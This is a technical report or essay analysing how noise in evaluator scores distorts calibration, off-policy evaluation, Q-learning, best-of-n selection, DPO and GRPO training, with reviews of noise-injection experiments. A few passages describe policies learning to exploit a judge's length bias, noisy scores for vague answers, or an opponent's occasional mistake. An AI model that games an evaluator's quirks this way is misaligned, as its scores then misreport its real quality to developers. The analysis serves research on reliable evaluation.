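Minimizing squared error still gives the expected score in this case, but that score is too low, so the error persists. This probably affects many logs of good outputs. The answers in Yagubyan's experiment, for example, scored close enough to the upper limit for it to matter.

Noise that is larger for some outputs than for others does not change the expected score, but it makes ordinary squared error inefficient. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 for half the outputs in a log and 1.4 for the other half. To estimate one average shared by all the outputs, the best method weights each score by the inverse of its noise variance. The plain average would need about 13 times as much data to be as precise. Such variation is probably common, given how much flip rates differed between questions in Yagubyan's experiment.

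One score per output is not enough to tell how noisy that output's scores are. Guessing the noise from the recorded score can make the fitted values less accurate, because the weight then depends on the error in that score. In the third row of the table above, for example, dividing by the square of the recorded time gives more weight to the runs that happened to be fast, so the learned time is too short.

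Errors that several outputs share are harder to average out. If m scores each have a noise variance of σ² and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each score's error has variance σ², the error in the mean of 100 scores has variance 0.01σ² when the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors, the variance is 0.109σ², and adding more scores cannot reduce it below 0.1σ². Errors shared by answers in one grading prompt partly cancel when the developer compares those answers. Shared errors do the most harm when they coincide with a feature of the outputs. If a judge scored all the legal answers in one prompt and was lenient, a value estimate fitted to those scores would be too high for legal answers.

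Lehtinen and colleagues tried a version of this by blurring the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar errors. Training was slower, but the final quality was within 0.1 decibels. This is encouraging only for redrawn noise, because their network kept receiving new examples with new errors, whereas a log contains each shared error once.

### When the score is an input

So far the noisy score has been the thing to predict. Developers also use scores to predict something else, most often when they calibrate a judge against human ratings. They collect a small set of outputs with both kinds of score and fit a line that converts one to the other. Noise in the judge's score then makes the line too flat, which statisticians call attenuation. If human ratings rise by b points for each point of expected score, the fitted slope is

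b × Var(q) / (Var(q) + σ²) = b × reliability

At a reliability of 0.5, the slope is half of b because extreme recorded scores are partly due to chance. Outputs that received a 9 have expected scores below 9 on average, and their human ratings are correspondingly lower.

The flatter line is not a mistake if the developer will only apply it to single scores. Suppose the average score is 6 on both scales, b is 1 and reliability is 0.5. For an output with a recorded score of 9, the calibration predicts a human rating of 7.5, which is the best linear prediction from one noisy score. The problem comes when the developer later starts averaging several gradings. The reliability of an average of k scores is

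k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

which is 0.8 for four scores with a reliability of 0.5. An average score of 9 should now convert to 8.4, but the old calibration still gives 7.5. So a developer who changes the number of gradings has to refit the calibration. The same applies to a more varied or less varied set of outputs, since that changes the reliability too.

Calibration can also get the average right but other quantities wrong. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) calibrated judges' scores with a straight line and compared them with human ratings. The average rating was almost exactly right, but the share of outputs rated 7 or higher was off by a median of 11.6 percentage points. Attenuation probably explains part of this error, because predictions from a flattened line vary less than the ratings and so cross a threshold too rarely or too often. The error nearly disappeared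 when the calibration directly predicted the probability of a rating of 7 or higher.

Noise in the human ratings is less of a problem for the line, where the ratings are the target and the squared-error argument applies, than for pass/fail labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard approach for these labels, which estimates how often the judge disagrees with human labels and then corrects the judge's pass rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in the human labels distort the estimated error rates. Suppose half the outputs are good, the judge wrongly passes 20% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 20% of good ones, and the human is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judge. Measured against the human's labels, both of the judge's error rates appear to be 26%, and J appears to be 0.48 instead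 of 0.6. If the human and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the judge can look better than it is.

### Reweighting a log to evaluate another policy

Noise has a more direct effect when a developer reweights logged scores to estimate how a new policy would perform. The estimate is the average of w × s over the n entries, where w is the new policy's probability for the output divided by the old policy's. Noise does not bias this average, because w multiplies an error whose mean is zero. To find the variance, first hold the input and the output fixed. Then w and q are constants, only the noise varies, and w × s has a variance of w²σ². Adding the variation between entries gives

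variance of the estimate = [Var(wq) + E(w²σ²)] / n

The weight enters the noise term squared, so a few large weights can dominate it. Suppose the new policy always chooses outputs that the old policy produced 1% of the time. The weight is 100 for one entry in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so E(w²) = 100. A log of 10,000 entries then averages out the noise only as well as 100 new gradings would.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in marketing messages. If the old policy chose among K messages at random, a policy that always picks one message for each user matches only about 1/K of the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulates a more extreme case with 10,000 possible recommendations, of which the new policy used ten. There, 1,000 log entries from a policy that concentrated on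 promising recommendations gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 entries from a policy that chose uniformly at random. The problem is worse for language models, because the weight for a response is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the weight is about 17,000. This coverage problem explains the poor reweighting results in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

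Large weights multiply the expected score as well as the noise, so they do not imply that noise is the main source of error. For a plain reweighted estimate, the noise and the expected score contribute to the variance in a ratio of roughly σ² to q², where σ is the noise standard deviation and q is the expected score. If q is 7 and σ is 0.6, noise contributes less than 1% of the variance, and regrading the log would barely improve the estimate. For pass/fail scores with q = 0.5, σ² and q² are both 0.25, so noise contributes about half.

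Doubly robust estimators reduce the first part of the variance. They use a value estimate v as a baseline and reweight only the difference between the recorded score and v:

estimate = average of [v̄ + w(s − v)]

Here v̄ is the average of the value estimate over the outputs the new policy would produce for that input. If v equals q exactly, the weighted difference contains only noise, and the first term of the variance falls to the ordinary variation between inputs. The second term, E(w²σ²)/n, stays the same because subtracting a fixed number from a noisy score does not reduce its noise. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) proves that this term is identical for both estimators and is zero only if the scores are deterministic. Noise therefore makes up a larger share of the variance as the value estimate improves. If v is typically wrong by 1 point and the noise is 0.6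 points, noise accounts for about a quarter of the weighted part.

The direct method has no such term because it averages v̄ alone and does not use the logged scores at this stage. But a developer usually fits the value estimate to noisy scores, so the noise enters through the fit instead. The direct method also tends to have more bias than the other two methods.

Another option is to limit the influence of large weights and accept some bias. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) proposes the SWITCH estimator, which uses the value estimate where weights are large and the logged scores elsewhere. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a formula that almost ignores very large values. In a test on simulated numbers with a mean of 1 and occasional extreme values,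 the plain average of ten samples had a mean squared error of 1.54, compared with 0.13 for the new estimator. But the new estimator was about 0.16 too low on average, and this bias remained with 10,000 samples.

All these results assume that the new policy is independent of the noise in the log. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the estimates are otherwise biased. A policy trained on the same log learns to favour outputs with lucky scores, and the estimate counts that luck as performance. Developers can avoid this by training the policy on one part of the log and evaluating it on another.

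### Value estimates that learn from other value estimates

Some tasks take several steps, such as an agent fixing a program by reading files, editing them and running tests. A value estimate for such a task predicts the total future score after each possible action. Q-learning, a classic method, trains it towards the target

score for this step + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions)

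where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. It does not arise when a log contains single responses with one score each, because there is no next step.

Here, noise with a mean of zero does cause bias. Suppose ten next actions all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite an older result for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m equally good actions, the target is too high by up to

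γε(m − 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a Q-learning target uses the highest of m value estimates for equally good actions, and the estimates have independent errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, where γ is the discount factor. For ten actions this is about 0.82γε. "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" proves that overestimation can occur even if the errors are not independent. If the errors of m equally good actions sum to zero and their average square is C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

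The inflated target then enters the estimate for the previous step, which enters the target for the step before that. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the choice of actions would not change, but in practice the errors are uneven, so a path through a task can look good merely because its values are harder to estimate.

Scoring noise is only one source of these errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues produced the same overestimation by fitting curves to exact values, and found it again in Atari games, which are deterministic. In some games the estimates rose far above the scores the policy could achieve, and its performance fell when the overestimation began. Cleaner scores would therefore reduce the overestimation but not eliminate it.

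*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced the classic remedy for overestimation, which trains two value estimates on different experiences. One chooses the best next action and the other supplies its value. If their errors are independent, the second estimate is no more likely to overrate an action because the first did. The result can instead be too low, because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that this underestimation can also be a problem, since training may settle at more than one approximate solution. Averaging several estimates is a weaker remedy because, as *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out, an average of overestimates is still an overestimate. That paper proposes taking the lowest of several estimates for each action.

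Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues developed for neural networks, uses the current network to choose an action and an older copy to value it. It made the Atari estimates much more accurate and improved the scores. But the two networks are closely related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial. In a graded log, frozen noise connects them further. If both networks learn from the same recorded score, they learn the same error, so when one overestimates an action, the other probably will too. To avoid this, developers would need to give each network a separate part of the log, or a separate grading of each step.

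## Mathematical analysis of selection, ranking and normalisation

### The winner's curse

Zero-mean noise cancels when a developer averages many scores, but not when the developer picks the highest one. An output can rank first in its group because it is good, because random error raised its score, or both. Winning scores are therefore too high on average, even if the evaluator's scores for any one output are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the same thing happens when managers pick the project with the highest estimated value. The chosen project tends to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

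The size of the effect is easy to derive for normal distributions. Suppose the expected scores of the outputs for one input have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the scoring noise has standard deviation σ. Among outputs with a recorded score of s, the average expected score is

E(q | s) = μ + λ(s − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here λ is the reliability. The highest of n recorded scores averages μ + m√(τ² + σ²), where m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Putting that score into the first formula gives the winner's average expected score, μ + λm√(τ² + σ²). The difference between the two is the winner's curse:

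overstatement = (1 − λ) m √(τ² + σ²) = mσ√(1 − λ)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the same formula. If all the outputs are equally good, λ is 0 and the overstatement is mσ. The table shows the results when τ and σ are both 1, so reliability is 0.5. All values are averages, in points above the mean.

| Outputs in the group | Highest recorded score | Expected score of that output | Highest expected score in the group |
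|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

With eight outputs, half of the winner's apparent lead comes from evaluator noise. The noise also reduces the developer's real improvement by about 0.4 points, because the output with the highest recorded score is often not the best one. Grading more outputs still helps, but it also increases the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality.

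The optimizer's curse is weaker when the candidates clearly differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with a noise standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate exceeded its true value by 0.85 when the alternatives were equally good, by 0.54 when their true values were one point apart, and by 0.07 when they were three points apart. These figures come from the 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-point gap because of a simulation error.

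Choosing the top score also favours outputs whose scores are noisier. If ten outputs are equally good and the evaluator scores one of them without noise, that output wins only when the other nine all have negative errors, which happens about once in 500 groups. Arbuzov cites an example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools. This was four times their share of all schools, and it happened because small schools' average scores vary more by chance.

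### Training on the best-scored outputs

The winner's curse does limited damage if a model only imitates the winners. The selected outputs are worse than they look, but in the eight-output example they are still one point better than average. Scoring noise that is equally large for all outputs also leaves no pattern in the selected text for a policy to copy, unlike persistent error such as a judge's preference for long answers.

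The damage is greater if the developer uses the winners' recorded scores to predict how well the new policy will do. In the eight-output example, that would double the apparent improvement. Similar mistakes are common elsewhere. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that all but two of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* evaluated policies with a method prone to the winner's curse. A later section covers measurements of the curse in loops where a model repeatedly trains on its own best outputs.

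Some developers instead keep every output that scores above a threshold. If τ and σ are still 1 and the threshold is one point above the mean, about 24% of outputs pass. Their recorded scores average 1.83 points above the mean, but their expected scores average only 0.92 points above it, which is below the threshold. About 55% of the outputs that pass would fail if the developer used expected scores.

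Thresholds are also sensitive to errors that affect all outputs, such as a provider's update that makes a judge more lenient. Adding the same amount to every score changes how many outputs pass a fixed threshold, but not which ten score highest. Arbuzov simulated a related problem, in which the quality of 100 candidates for ten places drifted without anyone noticing. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the achievable quality however large the drift. A fixed threshold captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places unfilled. If the new candidates really are worse, though, leaving places unfilled may be the right decision.

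A stricter selection is also more arbitrary. At a reliability of 0.5, a developer who regrades everything and selects again would keep about two thirds of the same outputs when selecting the top half of a log, but about a third when selecting the top 10%. Human reviewers show a similar pattern. In 2014 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent some papers to two separate committees, and Arbuzov reports that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted.

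### Preference pairs and near-ties

A preference pair records which output scored higher but not by how much. A pair with scores of 7.1 and 7.0 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 9 and 3, although noise could easily have produced the smaller gap. For normal scores and noise, the probability that the higher-scoring output really has the higher expected score is

P(correct label) = Φ(λD / √(2λσ²))

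where D is the gap between the recorded scores. With τ and σ at 1 this is Φ(D/2):

| Gap between recorded scores | Probability that the label is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |

If the developer pairs outputs at random, 25% of the labels are wrong. Pairing the best of eight with the worst reduces this to about 4%, because the recorded gap averages four points. This is a good reason for rules like LLM-jp-4's. The drawback is that most of the graded outputs go unused.

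DPO does not use the score gap. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every pair has the same weight in the update. Later, a pair's weight is larger the more the policy disagrees with the label. If the policy's implied probability for the better output is 90%, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.9. Across many similar pairs, the updates from correct and wrong labels therefore cancel when 90% of the labels are correct. A single pair with frozen noise keeps the same label throughout training, so if that label is wrong, no correct labels offset it.

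With hard labels, the fitted reward gap between two outputs depends only on how often one beats the other, so the size of the learned reward also depends on the evaluator's noise. For responses A and B from the first section, the gap is 0.57 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.96 if the standard deviation is 0.6. A developer who combines pairs from a steady judge and an erratic one therefore mixes two reward scales.

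### Asking a model for a high score

Another method uses the whole log without selecting anything. The developer puts each recorded score in front of its output during training, then asks the trained model for an output with a high score. The model learns the probability of each output given the score, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

P(output) × P(score | output)

The second factor is large for any output that is likely to get the requested score, even if it would get it by luck.

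*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) studies this problem in tasks where the environment is random. In one, an agent has three possible actions. The first always earns one point, and the other two are gambles. If a gamble wins or loses five points with equal probability, every record with a score of 5 contains a gamble. A model asked for a score of 5 will therefore gamble, and will earn 0 on average instead of 1. In another task, the agent plays Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can win for certain by playing well, or win quickly by stacking four pieces in that column if the opponent doesn't block it. An agent trained on examples of quick wins learns to rely on the opponent's mistake.

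Randomness in the evaluator usually does less harm than randomness in the environment. If scoring noise is equally large for every output and reliability is 0.5, asking for a score two points above the mean produces outputs whose true quality averages one point above it. The outputs fall short of the requested score, but asking for a higher score still produces better outputs.

The problem returns if some outputs have noisier scores than others. Suppose a judge always gives plain answers 8, but gives vague answers 10 half the time and 4 the other half. Vague answers have a lower average score, 7, but a model asked for an answer that scores 10 will always write a vague one. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores showed this pattern in Lau's experiment.

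Agent logs can contain luck in the agent's work as well as luck in the grading. An agent may guess at a fix for a program without investigating the fault, and the guess may happen to work. Regrading the fix would give the same high score, so developers would have to run the agent again to discover the luck in the guess.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

In GRPO, an output's advantage depends on how its score compares with the rest of its group, even though no winner is chosen. Suppose eight outputs all have the expected score q. Each recorded score is q + σz, where z is a random draw with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the group mean removes q, and dividing by the group standard deviation removes σ, so the advantages are the same whether the noise is one point or a thousandth of a point. If the noise is normal, the highest-scoring output has an average advantage of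 +1.58 and the lowest-scoring has −1.58. Real differences between outputs, scored without noise, would produce advantages of the same size.

Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so noise of a thousandth of a point would produce advantages of about a thousandth. Standard GRPO usually has a safeguard against division by zero, but it helps only when score differences are extremely small. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation.

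Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates. For an input with K sampled outputs, they prove that

variance of the update ≥ (1/K) × (σ²/V) × E‖∇ log π‖²

V is the variance of the recorded scores for that input, and the last factor is the average squared size of the gradient of an output's log-probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that inputs whose scores vary little produce disproportionately noisy updates. However, V includes the noise, so σ²/V is one minus the reliability and cannot exceed 1. As the outputs become more alike, the limit therefore approaches a fixed value, reached when the update is pure noise, rather than growing indefinitely. Without the division, the corresponding limit contains σ² instead of σ²/V, so it approaches zero as the noise does.

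Pure noise has no preferred direction, so the updates from many inputs partly cancel, but they still move the model. Wang and colleagues show that if every update is independent noise, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can do more harm when the small differences between rewards come from persistent error. If a judge gives the longer of otherwise equal answers an extra hundredth of a point, GRPO turns that hundredth into full-sized rewards and penalties that push the model towards longer answers every time. A reward model that has learned the random grading errors recorded in a log could cause this.

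### How often noise reverses an advantage

Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of an advantage, but noise can. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often the sign is correct for an output whose true score is one standard deviation from the group mean:

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

G is the group size, and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true scores in the group divided by the noise variance. In a group of eight, the probability is 78% at an SNR of 0.5, 86% at 1, 93% at 2 and 98% at 4.

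Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because most outputs are less than one standard deviation from the mean. Averaged over all outputs in a normally distributed group, an SNR of 1 gives the correct sign only 75% of the time. They also mention errors shared by outputs in a group, but these should usually matter less, because subtracting the group mean removes any error common to the whole group.

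Groups of similar outputs can have a much lower SNR. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's experiment, and the expected scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the SNR is 0.11 and only about 60% of the advantages have the correct sign. GRPO rescales all of them to full size, including those with the wrong sign.

Regrading the same text would reveal only some of the errors that Zheng and colleagues studied. They had three judges score travel plans for groups of people, then reworded or rearranged the plans without changing their content. For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the scores had a variance of 0.42 when the text was identical and 1.10 when it was reworded or rearranged. Gemini 3 Flash always gave identical text the same score, but it raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 when the travellers were discussed in a different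 order. Outputs in a GRPO group naturally vary in wording and order, so such errors can reverse advantages even if the judge always scores identical text the same.

### What happens without the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested removing the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, and a reward model scored eight outputs per prompt. Some runs rewarded quality alone, while others multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much an output differed from the rest of its group, in either word sequences or meaning. GPT-4o judged the trained models on AlpacaEval and the creative-writing part of ArenaHard.

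| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with division | Without | ArenaHard win rate, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × variety of word sequences | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved five of the six results. The sixth fell by less than a point, within the error margins of three to four points. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where answers were scored only as right or wrong.

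Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise, which the division magnifies when the true values are close together. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because removing the division also changes how much each prompt contributes to training and how large the updates are. A reward model also normally gives the same text the same score, so its errors are mostly persistent. The results suggest that magnifying small differences in an imperfect score is harmful, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of scoring noise.

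Developers can also keep the division and drop the inputs where it is riskiest. Wang and colleagues rank inputs by the variance of their recorded scores and train only on those with the highest variance, which improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding tasks. This should work well when the evaluator is equally noisy on every input. Otherwise, the filter may select inputs on which the evaluator is noisier, because noise raises the variance just as real differences do.

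### The case for dividing

Division is useful when the scores are reliable, because small differences are then real. Suppose eight versions of a program take between 10.0 and 10.1 seconds, and the timing is accurate to a thousandth of a second. The fastest version really is better, but without division a policy would learn much less from this group than from one whose running times differ by several seconds. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that equalising the groups also makes training more stable, because a few inputs with widely spread scores cannot dominate the updates.

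With pass/fail scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without the division, it is proportional to the variance. A group with one pass out of eight therefore has 66% as much influence as a group with four passes in GRPO, compared with 44% without the division. If the one pass is correct, this extra weight helps the policy learn from hard problems.

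Pass/fail scores also limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can magnify differences between scores. In a group of eight with mixed verdicts, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling factor varies by at most a factor of 1.51, as Li, Jiang and colleagues point out. Fractional scores have no such limit. In their study, models recommended films to Reddit users, and one possible score for a film was the share of people replying who had named it. If 40 people replied and only one output in the group matched any film they named, that output would get the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named its film.

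This turned out to be a worst case. One run with fractional scores and division became unstable, but another trained normally once output length was controlled. Division improved results with both fractional and pass/fail scores at the one model size tested.

Noisy verdicts can still do harm even though magnification is limited. If all eight outputs are wrong and the evaluator passes 20% of wrong outputs at random, 83% of such groups will contain both passes and failures. An accurate evaluator would fail all eight, and the model would learn nothing from the group under GRPO. If the noisy evaluator passes exactly one, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. DAPO discards groups with identical scores, so it would keep these mixed groups.

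Discarding groups causes a selection effect even with a perfect evaluator. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time. Among groups of eight attempts with at least one success, the average pass rate is about 15%, so the group mean makes the problem look easier than it is, and correct answers get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this bias but does not remove it.

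Developers can check which case they are in by regrading a sample of outputs from several groups. If scores within a typical group have a much larger standard deviation than repeated scores for one output, most of the differences that GRPO magnifies reflect expected score. If the two standard deviations are about equal, most of those differences are noise, and omitting the division by the group's standard deviation is probably better.

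## Training experiments with deliberately added noise

### How the experiments work

With a real evaluator, nobody knows which scores are wrong, so their effect on training is hard to measure. Experimenters therefore start with scores that are nearly always right, such as verdicts on mathematics problems with known answers, and corrupt a known share of them. They train one model on the corrupted scores and another on the originals, then test both with the accurate evaluator. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference comes from the added noise.

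Experimenters can freeze the added noise or redraw it, and they can take outputs from a fixed dataset or from the policy as it trains. A graded log has frozen noise and fixed outputs, but most of the public debate about noise tolerance concerns experiments in which the policy generates new outputs.

### Noise in a fixed dataset

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared about 8,700 pairs of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns a reward for each response and thresholds that divide the difference between two rewards into seven ranges, one for each level. To add noise, they replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn uniformly at random, then trained Llama-3.1-8B for five passes over the data. The pairs and their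 noisy labels stayed the same throughout training. Two benchmarks measured how often the reward model preferred the better response, where guessing scores about 0.5.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

A model can learn a lot even when three quarters of its labels are random, because a random label favours the right response as often as the wrong one (three of the seven levels each) and is a tie otherwise. With 75% of the labels replaced, about 57% still favour the right response and 32% favour the wrong one, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by nearly two to one.

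Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels up or down by one level. This had almost no effect on RewardBench scores, which stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 and were highest when every label was moved. A simple explanation is that a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. The researchers instead credit the learned thresholds with absorbing a systematic bias, but the labels moved up or down with equal probability, so there was little consistent bias to absorb.

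Real scoring noise is probably closer to these small moves than to random replacement. It mostly reverses close comparisons, where choosing the wrong response matters least, whereas random replacement is just as likely to reverse an obvious one. For the same share of wrong labels, scoring noise should therefore do less harm than the table suggests.

The small differences in the table are not reliable. The paper gives one result per condition, and the scores for one-level moves varied by almost four points without any trend. The drop at 25% random labels is about the same size, and it does not appear on RM-Bench.

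*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) used data much closer to a graded log. A small language model chose one of ten possible purposes for each customer message to a bank. The log recorded its choice and whether the choice was right, but not the correct answer when it was wrong. Yuan trained the model on 5,000 log entries, using squared error to make its probability for the chosen option match the recorded outcome. That probability is a value estimate, and the model's policy is to choose the option with the highest estimate.

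Yuan flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the outcomes once and stored the result. Accuracy, which was about 93% without noise, fell by 0.6, 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points. These losses are small because Yuan stopped training early, keeping the version of the model that best predicted the recorded outcomes in a tenth of the log held out from training. When training continued for all ten passes with 30% flips, the model memorised the flips and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, below the 85.1% it had before any training.

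The early-stopping rule needs no clean data. The held-out outcomes also contain errors, but the model has not trained on them, so memorising the errors in the training entries makes its predictions on the held-out entries worse. The rule stopped training before the collapse in all three runs, though each noise rate had only one run.

Yuan's model also shows how noisy pass/fail scores affect a value estimate. When 20% of scores are flipped, a choice that is right with probability a has an expected recorded score of 0.2 + 0.6a. The model was right about 91% of the time, which gives an expected score of 0.744, and its average confidence was 0.743. It had learned the expected score almost perfectly, so its confidence greatly understated its accuracy. A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula to estimate the true accuracy, as a later section explains.

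Yuan compared this method with imitating only the choices recorded as right. With 30% of the labels flipped, only about 13% of those records were wrong, because the original model had usually chosen correctly, but about 55% of the choices recorded as wrong were actually right. Learning from both kinds of record still gave an accuracy of about 89%, compared with 87% for imitation, which suggests that noisy records of failure can be worth keeping.

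### The case that noise only slows learning

When the noise is redrawn during online training, more training might average it away. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a strong version of this claim for GRPO. They argue that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches.

Their derivation considers one input. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a bad output. The evaluator then passes an output with probability

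q = 1 − (false-negative rate) − Jp

Good outputs pass more often than bad ones by J. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. The update changes the log-odds of a bad output in proportion to this gap times p(1 − p), because the policy learns only when it produces both kinds of output. Converting log-odds back to a probability adds another factor of p(1 − p). The equation of motion is

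dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. When there are several kinds of good and bad output, the equation gains another positive factor, which affects the speed but not the direction.

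The result depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator gives only passes and failures, and its errors depend only on whether the output is good.
- The policy writes new outputs for every update, and each update is small.
- There is no penalty for drifting from the reference model (the KL penalty).
- Chance variation between groups averages out.
- Each input has its own p, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all inputs.
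- The policy sometimes writes a good output at the start, since training cannot reinforce something that never occurs.

Rad and colleagues say that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. This is a good approximation when the policy is right about half the time, but the slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. With a perfect evaluator, σ shrinks as bad outputs become rare, so dividing by σ amplifies the remaining learning signal. If the evaluator sometimes marks good outputs as bad, σ stays large. For example, if both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5. According to the equation, reducing bad outputs from 50% to 10% then takes 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect evaluator, and reducing them to 1% takes 4.9 times as many. A noisy run can therefore lag for a very long time even if noise doesn't change the end point.

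To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped test verdicts, redrawing the noise independently for each new output, and used no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and tested the models on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
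|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, models improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The collapse was much faster than the equation implies for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model began writing answers longer than the length limit. The software counted these as failures, which would have lowered J further.

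The experiment does not test the claim about where the runs would eventually have ended. Training lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes over the problems, and every noisy run finished below the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they remain "agnostic" on that question.

The equation can also explain why the two runs with a J of 0.3 differed. At the start, the policy failed about 87% of the time. At that failure rate, J/σ is 2.3 times as large when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives, because false passes for the many bad outputs outnumber the passes for the few good ones. Once the policy succeeds more than half the time, the equation predicts that false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

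### Does more compute close the gap?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for one pass over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As in Rad and colleagues' experiment, they used new outputs and redrew the noise. They varied the two error rates separately from 0% to 50%, and varied compute by sampling 8, 16 or 32 outputs per problem.

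More outputs helped, but noisy runs still finished below clean ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which doubling the number of outputs adds 3.4 percentage points to the larger model's final accuracy. They conclude that compute cannot make up for a poor evaluator.

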